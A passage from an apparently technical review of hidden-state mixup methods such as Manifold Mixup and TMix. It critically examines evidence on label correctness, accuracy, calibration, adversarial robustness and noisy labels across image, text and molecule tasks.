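Hidden mixing might reduce the error on cliffs by separating the classes more widely. But it might also increase the error, because a low mixing loss favours features that vary little within each class, and a hydroxyl group that decides the activity of one pair may vary freely among the other molecules. A network that drops this feature would give nearly the same prediction for both sides of an unseen cliff. Finding out which effect is stronger would require training the same network with and without mixing and comparing the errors on cliff molecules.

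The existing studies of hidden mixing on molecules were designed for other purposes:

- Ling and colleagues averaged graph vectors on two molecule benchmarks, NCI1 and ogbg-molhiv, and the scores moved by less than one point from ordinary training. Neither score separates cliff molecules from the rest.
- Kim, Willette and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Molecular Property Prediction via Densifying Scarce Labeled Data*, applied Manifold Mixup to drug-activity data, with mixed results. They combined each labelled molecule with unlabelled ones and kept the original label, so there was no interpolated label to test.
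- Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Smiles-based bioactivity prediction through molecular encoder selection and data augmentation*, did average both the hidden vectors and the potencies, always half and half.

Lee and colleagues' data had no molecules with a potency between 10 and 13 on the logarithmic scale. They paired molecules at 9 to 10 with those at 13, which produced 195 artificial examples at about 11. Their score in a drug-discovery competition rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on the public part of the test set, which had about 50 molecules. They suggest that the empty range may reflect an activity cliff and that the artificial examples make the potencies more continuous, but caution that the examples may not correspond to real molecules. However, a gap in potency is an activity cliff only if the molecules on either side are similar. If there were a cliff, continuous targets would smooth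 over the jump that the model needs to learn.

Woo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing CYP3A4 Inhibition Prediction Using a Hybrid GNN–ML Model with Data Augmentation*, choose their pairs in a way that works against mixing across a cliff. Their model predicts how strongly a molecule inhibits a liver enzyme, in per cent. Within each batch, the method scores every pair by

$$S = w_g\, s_g + w_y\, s_y, \qquad s_y = 1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{R},$$

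where s_g is the cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors, R is the range of inhibition values in the data, and the weights w_g and w_y add up to 1. It then favours pairs with a high score for Manifold Mixup. The two sides of a cliff have a high s_g but a low s_y. With equal weights and a range of 100, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 and inhibition values of 10% and 90% scores 0.575.

The method can still pair molecules whose representations are far apart. Two molecules with a similarity of 0.4 score 0.70 if both have an inhibition of 10%, so the method would prefer them to the cliff pair. All their mixes get a target of 10%, including any that lie close to a strong inhibitor. Woo and colleagues' model also uses contrastive learning, so the effect of their pairing rule alone is unknown.

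## How often is the label wrong when it is checked?

Nobody has a reliable error rate for the labels in hidden mixing, and the two studies that come closest to providing one seem to disagree. Kong and colleagues decoded mixed sentence vectors and found that wrong labels were widespread. Venkataramanan and colleagues measured distances between image representations and suggested that most mixes lie in the empty space between classes. The evidence for input mixing is more direct, because people can look at a mixed photograph and describe it.

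### Turning a mixed vector back into a sentence

Kong and colleagues use BERT to turn a sentence x into a single vector h, and Llama-3-8B, a larger language model that generates text, to turn the vector back into a sentence. Llama's prompt represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, but BERT's vectors are in a different format, so a one-layer network A, the adaptor, converts h into a vector Llama can use. They place A(h) in the prompt as if it were a word, next to an instruction to generate the original sentence.

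Training the adaptor minimises

$$-\log P(x \mid A(h)),$$

where P is the probability that Llama assigns to the original sentence. The first stage uses text from four large public collections and changes only the adaptor. The second, on the task's own data, is needed because training BERT to classify shifts its sentence vectors. To decode a mix, the program passes the average of two BERT vectors through the adaptor and has Llama write a sentence. All the adaptor's training uses vectors of actual sentences, never mixed ones.

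One even mix combined "What state did the Battle of Bighorn take place in?", which asks for a location, with "What do you call a newborn kangaroo?", which asks for an entity. It decoded to a question about the name of a four-legged animal in North America. This question blends the two topics but asks only for an entity, while the linear label gives half its weight to location, so this is an inside intrusion. The mix of the Milky Way and Mercury questions, an outside intrusion, also decoded to a request for an entity.

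Kong and colleagues counted such cases in 100 random generated sentences from TREC, a data set that sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they ask for. They gave GPT-4o each sentence with its mixed label and asked whether the sentence could have that label. If it answered no, they used a second prompt to ask for the single best class, which determined whether the intrusion was inside or outside. They describe intrusion as widespread at every mixing ratio, but found less of it as the mix moved closer to one of its sources. They don't give percentages for this trend in the text.

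The judge's tolerance for small errors could produce this trend by itself. Suppose every mix decodes to a question of the heavier source's class. The linear label is then off by 0.5 for an even mix and by 0.1 for a 90/10 mix, so a tolerant judge would reject the first label and accept the second.

### Mixing errors or decoding errors?

A sentence can end up in the wrong class because of the mixing or because of the decoding. To help distinguish these causes, one could decode unmixed vectors and audit the results in the same way, but Kong and colleagues do not report this control.

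The paper did check the decoder another way, by comparing the embeddings of original sentences with those of their reconstructions. The two were about as similar as two different sentences from the same class. The paper takes this as a sign that the meaning survives, but a decoder that always wrote a different sentence of the right class could produce the same result. Such a decoder might be good enough for an audit of classes. In a plot of two classes, the reconstructions mostly stayed with their own class, though the plot doesn't show how many didn't.

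The 90/10 mixes described earlier show why this matters. The question about the US Air Force's motto contains nothing from the one about Elvis Presley, and the decoder might have made an equally large error with the state motto question alone. The same is true of the Kentucky Derby horses that the decoder turned into New York taxis.

The adaptor's training also makes a large difference. The first stage did not use TREC, so the adaptor learned about TREC's questions only in the second. In a test with one labelled question per class, Kong and colleagues skipped the second stage and trained the classifier on both the real sentences and the ones the adaptor produced. Accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 36.8% with no added sentences. This is an extreme case, but it shows that sentences from a poorly trained adaptor can lower accuracy.

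Even a perfect decoder would have trouble with an ambiguous point, because it has to write a definite question. Llama's word choice is partly random, so the same vector might produce a question about a location on one run and about an entity on the next. If each happened half the time, every sentence would contradict the 50/50 label, yet the sentences as a group would fit it. The audit checked sentences individually, but decoding each vector many times and counting the classes would test the soft label itself.

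The judge adds uncertainty. The prompts don't define how close a soft label has to be, and the second doesn't let the judge answer that a sentence fits two classes or none. The sample is also small. With 100 sentences, an intrusion rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If the sentences were spread evenly over five mixing ratios, the margin at each ratio would be about 22 points, so only a steep trend would be detectable.

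The audit is good evidence that linear labels often don't fit the decoded sentences, which is a good reason not to train on those sentences with those labels. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary hidden mixing, which trains on the vectors without decoding them.

### Do mixed images land near other classes?

Venkataramanan and colleagues looked for intrusion without decoding anything. Take the mixed representations in a batch, Z̃, and a set Z of representations of real images from classes that are not part of the mix. Their intrusion distance is the average squared distance from each mix to its nearest neighbour in Z:

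$$\mathrm{ID}(\tilde{Z}, Z) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{Z}|}\sum_{\tilde{z}\in\tilde{Z}}\ \min_{z\in Z}\lVert \tilde{z}-z\rVert^2.$$

A larger distance should mean less intrusion. On the CIFAR-100 training images, with an 18-layer network, the results were nearly identical:

| Method | Intrusion distance |
|---|---|
| Input mixup | 0.46 |
| Manifold Mixup | 0.47 |
| AlignMixup | 0.45 |
| MultiMix | 0.46 |
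| Dense MultiMix | 0.47 |

Venkataramanan and colleagues suggest that real data fill only a tiny part of a space with roughly a thousand dimensions, so a mix will most likely land in a gap between classes. That is plausible, since the mixes that Chidambaram and colleagues measured in pixel space also stayed far from third classes. Sohn and colleagues found that mixes near a third class lowered accuracy, but their data had at most 20 features, which leaves much less empty space.

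But a distance of 0.46 doesn't establish this unless we also know how far a real image is from its nearest neighbour in its own class. The closest available figure is the average distance between test images of the same class, which was 2.04 with AlignMixup and 0.92 with Dense MultiMix. If all these figures use the same units, an intrusion distance of about 0.46 is under a quarter of that average with AlignMixup and half of it with Dense MultiMix. Because similar intrusion distances can be such different fractions of the average, the table can't be used to rank the methods.

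Averaging can also hide collisions. If 2% of the mixes landed exactly on an image from a third class and the rest were 0.47 away, the average would still be 0.46. Counting the mixes that fall within some small distance of such an image would be more informative.

The set Z is probably also too small. It apparently comes from the same batch as the mixes, which contains only 128 of the 50,000 training images. The image that a mix most resembles would be in that batch only about once in 390 times, so the measured distance to the nearest neighbour is usually too large.

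The definition doesn't seem to work for MultiMix, which mixes the whole batch, so no class in the batch is left to measure against. Venkataramanan and colleagues still report 0.46 for it. They may have used images from outside the batch, or the figure may reflect the ordinary input mixup that runs on half of MultiMix's batches.

The measure's main limitation is that it covers only third classes. If a mix of a cat and a dog is plainly a cat, the intrusion distance doesn't reflect the error in its label. It can also miss the error when two images of one class are mixed and the result belongs to another class. A large intrusion distance therefore doesn't show whether inside intrusion occurs, and inside intrusion may be the more common kind.

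The text audit and the image distances may not conflict, because they measure different things on different data. A distance can show that a mix has no real neighbours, whereas a decoder produces a sentence for any vector, even one with no real neighbours. The two could be connected by running the decoded sentence through BERT and checking whether its vector lands near the mix. If it does, a valid sentence occupies that spot, and its class is evidence against the interpolated label. If it lands far away, the decoder has replaced the mix with something else. Kong and colleagues compared embeddings in this way only for unmixed sentences.

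### What people see in a mixed photograph

All the human evidence concerns input mixing. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) showed 300 people even mixes of two ImageNet photographs, each for a tenth of a second. Viewers then typed what they had seen, with no list of classes to choose from. They reported only one of the two images in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%.

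A half-and-half label fits few of these individual reports. It also seems a poor fit for the viewers as a group, who would have to split evenly between the two images, because the image they saw was often predictable. Comparing how sharply brightness changes within each image predicted people's choice 74% of the time. A network trained on ordinary photographs also tended to recognise only one image, and when both the network and the viewers picked one, they agreed 79% of the time. The mixing ratio was always one half, so the preference for one image had to come from the images themselves, which the interpolated label ignores.

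People have no time to look around a picture in a tenth of a second, and they might report both images more often if they could study it. Collins and colleagues set no such limit in their three studies of mixed CIFAR-10 images. In each study, they asked people to predict how others would answer.

In the first study, 70 people saw 11 blends of each pair of images, ranging from all one image to all the other, and picked the blend that looked most like an even mix. The layout varied, with some people stepping through the blends in order and others seeing them shuffled. The typical choice was close to the true even mix. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the average choice was at least 0.15 away from it in at least one layout. Only nine pairs reached that threshold in every layout. Each layout had only about three to five people per pair, so many of the 101 could be noise.

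In the second study, 81 people estimated the ratios of 2,070 mixed images. Their estimates produced the S-shaped curve described earlier, but individual images departed from it in both directions. People judged one even mix of a car and a bird to be 87% car, and they judged a mix of 25% dog and 75% aeroplane to be 42% dog, which is closer to even than it really was. Their average confidence fell from 79% for 90/10 mixes to 63% for even ones.

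This design probably makes the interpolated label look better than it is, because people had to estimate how the image was mixed rather than say what it shows. They could estimate λ accurately even when λ is the wrong label. For example, someone who sees a cat with a faint dog over it can answer "90% cat" and still think it is a picture of a cat.

In the third study, Collins and colleagues no longer told people which two classes were in the mix. Eight people labelled 100 images that had been mixed at ratios of 25%, 50% or 75%, with two people per image. Each person gave the most likely class with a probability, a second class if they wanted, and any classes they could rule out. On average, 38.3% of the weight went to classes that were not in the mix, compared with the 80% expected if people had spread the weight evenly across all ten classes. For one even mix of a horse and a ship, people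 gave weight to several other classes.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how much of an input mixup label belongs on a third class, but 38.3% is probably too high. The procedure spread some leftover weight over every class that a person had not ruled out, so part of the 38.3% did not come from explicit answers. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny and hard to make out even before mixing, so some of the weight may reflect people being unable to tell what a picture shows rather than seeing a third class in it. There is no matching figure for the same people looking at unmixed images.

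### Does training on people's labels help?

Collins and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the 2,070 mixed ones, changing only the labels of the mixed images. They scored each network by the cross-entropy between its predictions and the votes of about 50 people per test image. A lower score means closer agreement with people, but not necessarily higher accuracy.

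| Labels for the mixed images | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| No mixed images | 2.02 ± 0.12 |
| Random | 2.11 ± 0.13 |
| Equal weight on all ten classes | 2.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear, as in input mixup | 1.65 ± 0.11 |
| People's average ratio | 1.78 ± 0.12 |
| People's ratio, softened by their confidence | 1.48 ± 0.06 |

Labels based on people's ratios did slightly worse than the linear labels, although the margins of error overlap. The best labels also used people's confidence, moving more weight from the two mixed classes to all ten when people were less sure. The amount added was 50 × 0.0001^ω, where ω is the confidence. Confidence was typically 63% for an even mix, which gives about 0.15. If this was added to each class before rescaling, nearly half of the label ended up on the eight classes not in the mix.

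Collins and colleagues did not test a linear label softened by the same amount, so the improvement could come mostly from softer labels in general rather than from what people saw in each image. The results therefore don't establish that the interpolated label's main fault is too much certainty about which two classes are present. The softening was also tuned on held-out images, an advantage the linear labels did not have, and when the score is based on human votes, predictions score better if their uncertainty matches people's. Softness can't be the whole explanation, though, since equal weight on all ten classes did worse than leaving the mixed images out.

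People can't label every mix in a full training run, so Collins and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to people's estimates of the mixing ratio for each pair of classes. They then used the curves to set the labels in ordinary input mixup with α = 1. Replacing λ with the ratio that people perceive made no measurable difference, with a cross-entropy of 1.16 against 1.15 for linear labels. The curves didn't account for people's confidence, and each was fitted to only 46 images. For a few pairs, the estimates didn't rise steadily with the mixing ratio. Better curves might do more.

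## When does hidden mixing raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Hidden mixing has mostly raised accuracy on small image benchmarks and on text with only a few labelled examples per class, where networks tend to overfit. Strong mixing has lowered accuracy on a harder image task, and mixing has slightly lowered it for a text classifier that already had thousands of labelled examples. All these cases used a linear label rule, so the rule's flaws alone don't explain why accuracy rose in some and fell in others.

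### Small images

Verma and colleagues trained three residual networks, the standard image classifiers of 2018, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table shows the average percentage test error over five runs for the smallest and the widest network.

| Data set | Network | Ordinary training | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
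| CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | 4.83 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide, 28 layers | 3.99 | 2.92 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 layers | 24.01 | 22.11 | 20.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide, 28 layers | 21.72 | 18.89 | 18.04 |
| SVHN | 18 layers | 2.89 | 2.76 | 2.27 |
| SVHN | Wide, 28 layers | 2.80 | 2.68 | 2.06 |

Manifold Mixup also had the lowest error on all three data sets with the third network, which has 34 layers. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its error was lower than input mixup's by more than three times the spread between runs.

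The comparison slightly favours Manifold Mixup, because Verma and colleagues tried seven values of α for it on CIFAR but only α = 1 for input mixup. Separate, longer runs suggest that this uneven tuning hardly mattered. As α rose from 0.5 to 2, input mixup's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 96.68% and 96.84%, while Manifold Mixup's rose from 96.76% to 97.23%. The two methods were nearly equal at α = 0.5, so hidden mixing had an advantage only when the mixing was stronger.

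Manifold Mixup also did better than some other ways of preventing overfitting. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the error was 4.96% with ordinary training, 5.09% with dropout, 4.77% with Cutout (which blanks out a patch of each image), 4.25% with input mixup and 3.77% with Manifold Mixup. Verma and colleagues tuned each method on held-out images.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from residual networks trained from scratch on at most tens of thousands of small photographs. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and often start from extensive pretraining. They may overfit less, or in different ways, so they may not gain the same one or two points.

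### Strong mixing on a harder task

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, whether mixing helped depended on its strength. With ordinary training, the 18-layer network reached 55.52% accuracy and 71.04% top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class was among its five most likely.

| α | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup | Manifold Mixup, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.47 | 58.70 | 73.59 |
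| 0.5 | 55.49 | 57.24 | 73.48 |
| 1 | 52.65 | 56.83 | 73.75 |
| 2 | 44.18 | 48.14 | 71.69 |

At α = 2, the best setting on CIFAR, Manifold Mixup was more than seven points worse than ordinary training. Input mixup did worse than Manifold Mixup at every α, and it was already harmful at α = 1, where Manifold Mixup still helped a little. Mixing inside the network therefore reduced the harm from strong mixing but did not eliminate it. Verma and colleagues give no spreads for these runs, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise.

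The top-5 column, however, shows that the right class was in the top five slightly more often than with ordinary training, even at α = 2. The network still narrowed an image down to a few candidates but was worse at picking the right one.

### Does mixing deeper work better?

Verma and colleagues argue that averages should be more meaningful in deeper layers, but their comparison of layers only partly supports this. The table shows the 18-layer network's accuracy after 2,000 epochs. "Block 1" means the output of the first block of layers, and so on. When a row lists several places, the program picks one at random for each batch.

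| Where mixing can happen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.27 | 76.40 |
| Input | 96.73 | 78.15 |
| Block 1 | 96.10 | 78.72 |
| Block 2 | 95.19 | 76.50 |
| Blocks 2 and 3 | 95.32 | 76.46 |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 96.51 | 79.31 |
| Input and block 1 | 96.94 | 78.93 |
| Input, blocks 1 and 2 | 97.23 | 79.60 |
| Input, blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 96.92 | 80.18 |

Mixing only after block 2, or after blocks 2 and 3, barely raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10, every combination that left out the input did worse than input mixup alone. Deeper layers did help when combined with earlier ones. Adding mixing after block 2 to mixing at the input and after block 1 raised accuracy by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is close to the spread between runs in the main experiment on that dataset, so it may be partly luck.

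One explanation is that deep mixes are too easy to fit. The network matched the interpolated labels best when mixing happened at the deepest layer tested. It may have done this by rearranging its representations of the training images, without learning much that helped on new ones. Kyunghyun Cho's argument about a linear output supports this explanation, since it holds that once the network fits the original examples, the mixes don't constrain it further. A second explanation is that mixing after block 2 never exposes the earlier layers to a mixed input, so it does little to stop them from overfitting.

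Either way, the comparison counts against the simple argument that hidden mixing helps because deep layers make the interpolated labels more consistent. If that were the reason, mixing only in deep layers should have worked well. But on CIFAR-10, the most useful single place to mix was the input, where the average of two photographs is least like a real one.

For text, the order was reversed. Chen and colleagues tested TMix on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, with ten labelled articles per class. Accuracy was 69.5% without mixing and 69.3% with mixing at the word vectors and the first two layers of BERT. Mixing at layers 3 and 4 raised it to 70.4%, at layers 6, 7 and 9 to 71.9%, and at layers 7, 9 and 12 to 74.1%. Adding layer 6 to the last set lowered accuracy to 72.2%.

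BERT's pretraining may explain the difference. Its upper layers already represent some of a text's meaning before any mixing, while the image networks started from random weights. Mixing in BERT's early layers also averages unrelated words that share a position. But the text comparison used only 40 labelled articles and has no reported spread, so the exact order of the layer sets is uncertain.

### A few labelled texts or thousands

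Kong and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of small and larger training sets, as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned BERT with and without mixing sentence vectors, using ten random seeds. The Yahoo task is to sort questions into ten topics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Training examples | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1 per class | 47.7 ± 3.2 | 51.6 ± 3.5 |
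| Yahoo | 5 per class | 58.9 ± 1.6 | 61.1 ± 2.0 |
| Yahoo | 10 per class | 62.1 ± 1.3 | 64.0 ± 0.9 |
| Yahoo | Full set | 69.1 ± 0.7 | 67.9 ± 1.2 |
| AG News | 1 per class | 70.1 ± 4.7 | 76.4 ± 2.4 |
| AG News | 5 per class | 80.7 ± 2.9 | 82.5 ± 1.8 |
| AG News | 10 per class | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 1.4 |
| AG News | Full set | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| TREC | 1 per class | 36.8 ± 6.6 | 37.7 ± 5.4 |
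| TREC | 5 per class | 59.2 ± 6.1 | 60.4 ± 7.8 |
| TREC | 10 per class | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 73.1 ± 6.0 |
| TREC | Full set | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 95.7 ± 1.0 |

With one example per class, mixing raised accuracy by 3.9 points on Yahoo and 6.3 on AG News. With the full training sets, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. If the margins are standard deviations over the ten runs, all four differences are at least 2.6 times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The differences on TREC are well within the variation between runs.

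Each "full set" here has only about 5,000 training examples. The accuracy losses therefore appeared with 500 examples per class on Yahoo and 1,250 on AG News, far fewer than in the public versions of these data sets.

Chen and colleagues also saw the gain shrink, but it did not become a loss. Their table compares TMix with the same BERT classifier trained without mixing. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

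| Data set | 10 labels per class | 200 per class | 2,500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +4.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DBpedia | +1.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Yahoo | +2.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| IMDB | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The strength of the mixing may explain the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues set α to 2 or 16 when they had fewer than 100 labels per class, and to 0.2 or 0.4 when they had more than 200. At α = 16, the mixing ratio rarely falls outside 0.3 to 0.7, so almost every example is a thorough blend, whereas at α = 0.2 most examples are close to a real text. TMix is therefore much closer to ordinary training when there is plenty of data. It also mixes at different layers, which might matter.

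The quality of the baseline makes a larger difference than either method. With ten labelled AG News articles per class, BERT without mixing scored 69.5% in one study and 83.6% in the other. The studies used different test samples and training settings, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the 14-point gap is three times the gain from TMix. Any method also has more room to improve a classifier that starts at 69.5%.

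TMix also raised the accuracy of the full MixText system, which adds unlabelled texts to the training data. On Yahoo with ten labelled texts per class, accuracy was 67.6% with TMix and 63.5% without it.

### Wrong labels or too much regularisation?

The drop in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet could come from too much regularisation or from wrong labels, since strong mixing can cause both. Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data, and too much of it lowers accuracy even when every label is right. Wrong labels teach the network something false. Raising α from 0.2 to 2 moves training further from the real examples. It also raises the average label error from 0.10 to 0.31 in the earlier calculation, where the true label jumps at the midpoint.

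Too much regularisation is a plausible cause, based on a comparison with CIFAR-100. Both data sets have 500 training images per class, and the same 18-layer network did well on CIFAR-100 at α = 2. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes, so the network had more to learn and less spare capacity. Zhang and colleagues had also reported underfitting with strong input mixup on ImageNet. But with more classes, a mixed representation may also be more likely to match that of another class, which would make more of the labels wrong.

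The losses on the full text sets don't show that interpolated labels are the cause either. Kong and colleagues also tested EDA, which randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words but keeps the original hard label. On the full sets, EDA lost 1.1 points on Yahoo, 1.3 on TREC and 0.4 on AG News, so a method without interpolated labels can lower accuracy about as much. EDA is an imperfect control, though, because it can also make labels wrong, for instance by deleting a word that decides the class.

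Kong and colleagues checked the labels of decoded mixes on TREC and found widespread intrusion. Yet mixing changed TREC accuracy by only about a point in either direction. If the decoded sentences represent the mixed vectors fairly, many wrong labels did little measurable harm.

Kong and colleagues ran a better test by keeping their decoded mixed sentences the same and changing only the labels. At every mixing ratio they tried, a classifier trained on hard labels chosen by a language model was more accurate than one trained on the interpolated labels. This is the most direct evidence from text that the interpolated label itself can lower accuracy. However, their classifiers trained on sentences, while ordinary hidden mixing trains on hidden vectors. The language model is also much larger than BERT, and its labels may carry knowledge that no averaging rule could supply.

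The strongest evidence of harm from third-class collisions comes from Sohn and colleagues, who mixed inputs on small tabular datasets. The closest equivalent for hidden mixing is a graph experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training when the label left out part of the mix.

### Likelihood and calibration

Accuracy measures only whether the network's most likely class is right. Negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p for the true class on test examples, also depends on how much probability the network gives that class, and lower is better. Manifold Mixup had the lowest negative log-likelihood for all nine combinations of network and data set that Verma and colleagues tested. With the 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood fell by 41%, from 0.200 to 0.118.

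Input mixup was less reliable. On SVHN it lowered the error of the 18-layer network from 2.89% to 2.76% but raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.136 to 0.212. The geometric mean of the network's probability for the true class fell from 87% to 81%, while Manifold Mixup raised it to 89%. Input mixup also reduced errors but worsened the probabilities for the other two networks on SVHN and the wide network on CIFAR-10. Training on soft labels probably left the networks too unsure about real images.

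Manifold Mixup avoided this even though it used α = 2, which makes the labels softer on average. Flattening may explain why. If training gathers each class into a small region, the network can be confident there and still be unsure in the space between classes.

The improvement in likelihood does not by itself show better calibration, because some of it reflects higher accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a class a probability of 80%. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, and Verma and colleagues did not report it. Liu and colleagues cite 2019 work by Thulasidasan and colleagues that found better calibration with input mixup, but this doesn't establish whether hidden mixing has the same effect.

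The rotated digits show how little we can learn about the labels from a better likelihood. On Task A, ordinary training and input mixup were both almost always wrong, but input mixup had the better negative log-likelihood (6.06 against 8.83) because mixing made the network less certain of its mistakes.

The evidence for TMix is a loss curve. Chen and colleagues trained on 200 labeled texts per class from IMDB and from Yahoo and tracked the loss on held-out texts. The loss rose sharply within about ten epochs with ordinary fine-tuning, a sign of overfitting, but stayed lower and steadier with TMix. This again suggests less overconfidence, but doesn't measure calibration directly.

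### Robustness to altered images

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the same label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time.

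Verma and colleagues found that mixing greatly improved accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 36.32% with ordinary training, 71.51% with input mixup and 77.50% with Manifold Mixup. On SVHN, the figures were 21.49%, 56.98% and 65.91%. But Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to the multi-step PGD attack. Mixing trains the network only along lines between examples, and an attacker who takes many steps can find other directions.

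A defence can appear to resist single-step attacks such as FGSM merely by hiding the gradient direction that the attacker needs, which is called gradient masking. To check for this, Verma and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps with no limit on how far it could change the image. Accuracy fell to 1% with input mixup and 0% with Manifold Mixup, so the attack could still use the gradients to cause errors. This makes masking a less likely explanation for the FGSM gains, but it does not show that the network is robust to a determined attacker.

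The results for ordinary distortions were less consistent. Verma and colleagues trained the 34-layer network on normal CIFAR-100 images and tested it on altered ones. For random rotations of up to 20 degrees, Manifold Mixup raised accuracy from 52.96% to 60.08%. Its lead on unaltered images was already 5.2 points, so most of this gain reflects a generally better classifier. When they shrank the images slightly and padded them with black, the gain was much larger, from 43.18% to 63.59%, though input mixup achieved most of it. When they zoomed in strongly on the centre, Manifold Mixup scored 11.49%, slightly below the 12.68% from ordinary training.

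All of these tests change the image but not its true label. When a small change does alter the true label, as adding "not" to a sentence or swapping an atom in a molecule can, the network's prediction should change too. A network that has become less sensitive to small changes could do better on these tests but worse on changes that alter the label, and none of these results rules that out.

### Training data that is already mislabelled

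Interpolated labels can also be wrong because the original labels were. Suppose that 40% of the training labels are wrong, independently of one another. In a random pair, both labels are wrong 16% of the time, exactly one is wrong 48%, and both are right 36%. Mixing leaves the average weight on wrong labels at 40%, but spreads it over 64% of the examples, most of which are only partly wrong. These figures don't determine whether spreading the error matters more than diluting it.

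*SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that mixing can spread wrong labels. It says that with 40% random label noise on CIFAR-10, input mixup lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and that Manifold Mixup causes a similar decline. The sources it cites support neither claim. For the first, it cites the work on over-training by Liu and colleagues, a different team, who trained on correctly labelled data and attributed the noise to mixing itself. For the second, it cites *RC-Mixup* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2024), which predicts numbers, not classes, and mixes only raw inputs.

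What Hwang and colleagues found fits dilution at least as well. They studied C-Mixup, which favours partners with similar target values by choosing example j for example i with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(y_i, y_j)}{b^2}\right),$$

where d is the distance between the two targets. A larger bandwidth b allows more distant partners. They trained networks to predict the thickness of semiconductor layers from reflected light and added random noise to some of the targets. As the share of noisy targets grew, the errors of C-Mixup and ordinary training rose by about the same amount, so mixing neither protected the network nor made things worse. The best bandwidth also grew, which means that broader mixing worked better on noisier data. Hwang and colleagues suspect dilution but don't claim that the trend always holds.

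*SelectMix*'s own experiments contradict its 12-point claim. Each cell below gives the best test accuracy in any epoch, followed by the average over the last ten epochs. All networks are residual networks.

| Data and share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 82.99 / 64.94 | 84.37 / 69.53 | 88.62 / 67.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human error | 77.24 / 62.45 | 82.44 / 68.25 | 87.36 / 65.55 |
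| Clothing1M, 38% natural | 62.08 / 58.55 | 67.53 / 64.22 | 68.24 / 67.93 |
| MNIST, 50% random | 99.37 / 99.27 | 99.48 / 71.17 | 99.47 / 80.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% random | 91.74 / 91.46 | 92.20 / 72.26 | 92.94 / 69.56 |

In the first three rows, both kinds of mixing beat ordinary training by either measure. The last two rows show losses of 19 to 28 points by the end of training. These rows are odd because networks usually end up memorising random labels, as ordinary training evidently did on CIFAR-10, yet on MNIST, with half the labels wrong, ordinary training lost only a tenth of a point from its peak. Another mixing method in the same MNIST comparison never exceeded 37%, which suggests that some runs failed. Without spreads or a repeat by another team, the two rows are weak evidence that mixing is dangerous on mislabelled data.

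The SelectMix method mixes raw inputs, and only for suspicious examples. It splits the training data into parts, predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, and flags every image whose prediction disagrees with its given label. It then mixes each flagged image with a partner and uses the label

$$\lambda\, y^{\text{given}} + (1-\lambda)\, y^{\text{predicted}}.$$

This label is wrong for a truly mislabelled image, although Liu and colleagues intend it to describe what is in the mixed image. If a cat is labelled "dog", the model correctly predicts "cat", and λ = 0.9, their algorithm takes the partner from the images predicted to be dogs. The mix is then 90% cat and 10% dog, but its label is 90% dog and 10% cat. In their diagram, the partner instead comes from the predicted class, which gives a mix of two cats, again labelled 90% dog.

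SelectMix still reached a final accuracy of 90.96% on CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, far above input mixup's 69.53%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the special pairing. Replacing every given label with the predicted one and then running ordinary input mixup gave a final accuracy of 89.92%.

### Why is hidden mixing rare in text generation?

A classifier needs one label per text, but a model that generates text needs a target at every position, which is the next token (a word or piece of a word). If we mix "The cat sat on the mat" half and half with "Prices rose sharply in June", the target after two words is half "sat" and half "sharply". In a ten-class problem, two examples share a label about a tenth of the time, and when they do, their mix keeps a hard label. But two unrelated texts rarely have the same next token, so almost every target would be split.

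Each prediction also depends on everything before it. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) gives this as the main obstacle because hidden states carry context from one step to the next, so averaging those of two texts mixes their meanings and distorts the signals needed to predict the next token. The split target is also a problem because a good language model has to learn how likely each of the many plausible tokens is after "The cat", and moving half the weight to a word from an unrelated sentence doesn't help it learn those probabilities.

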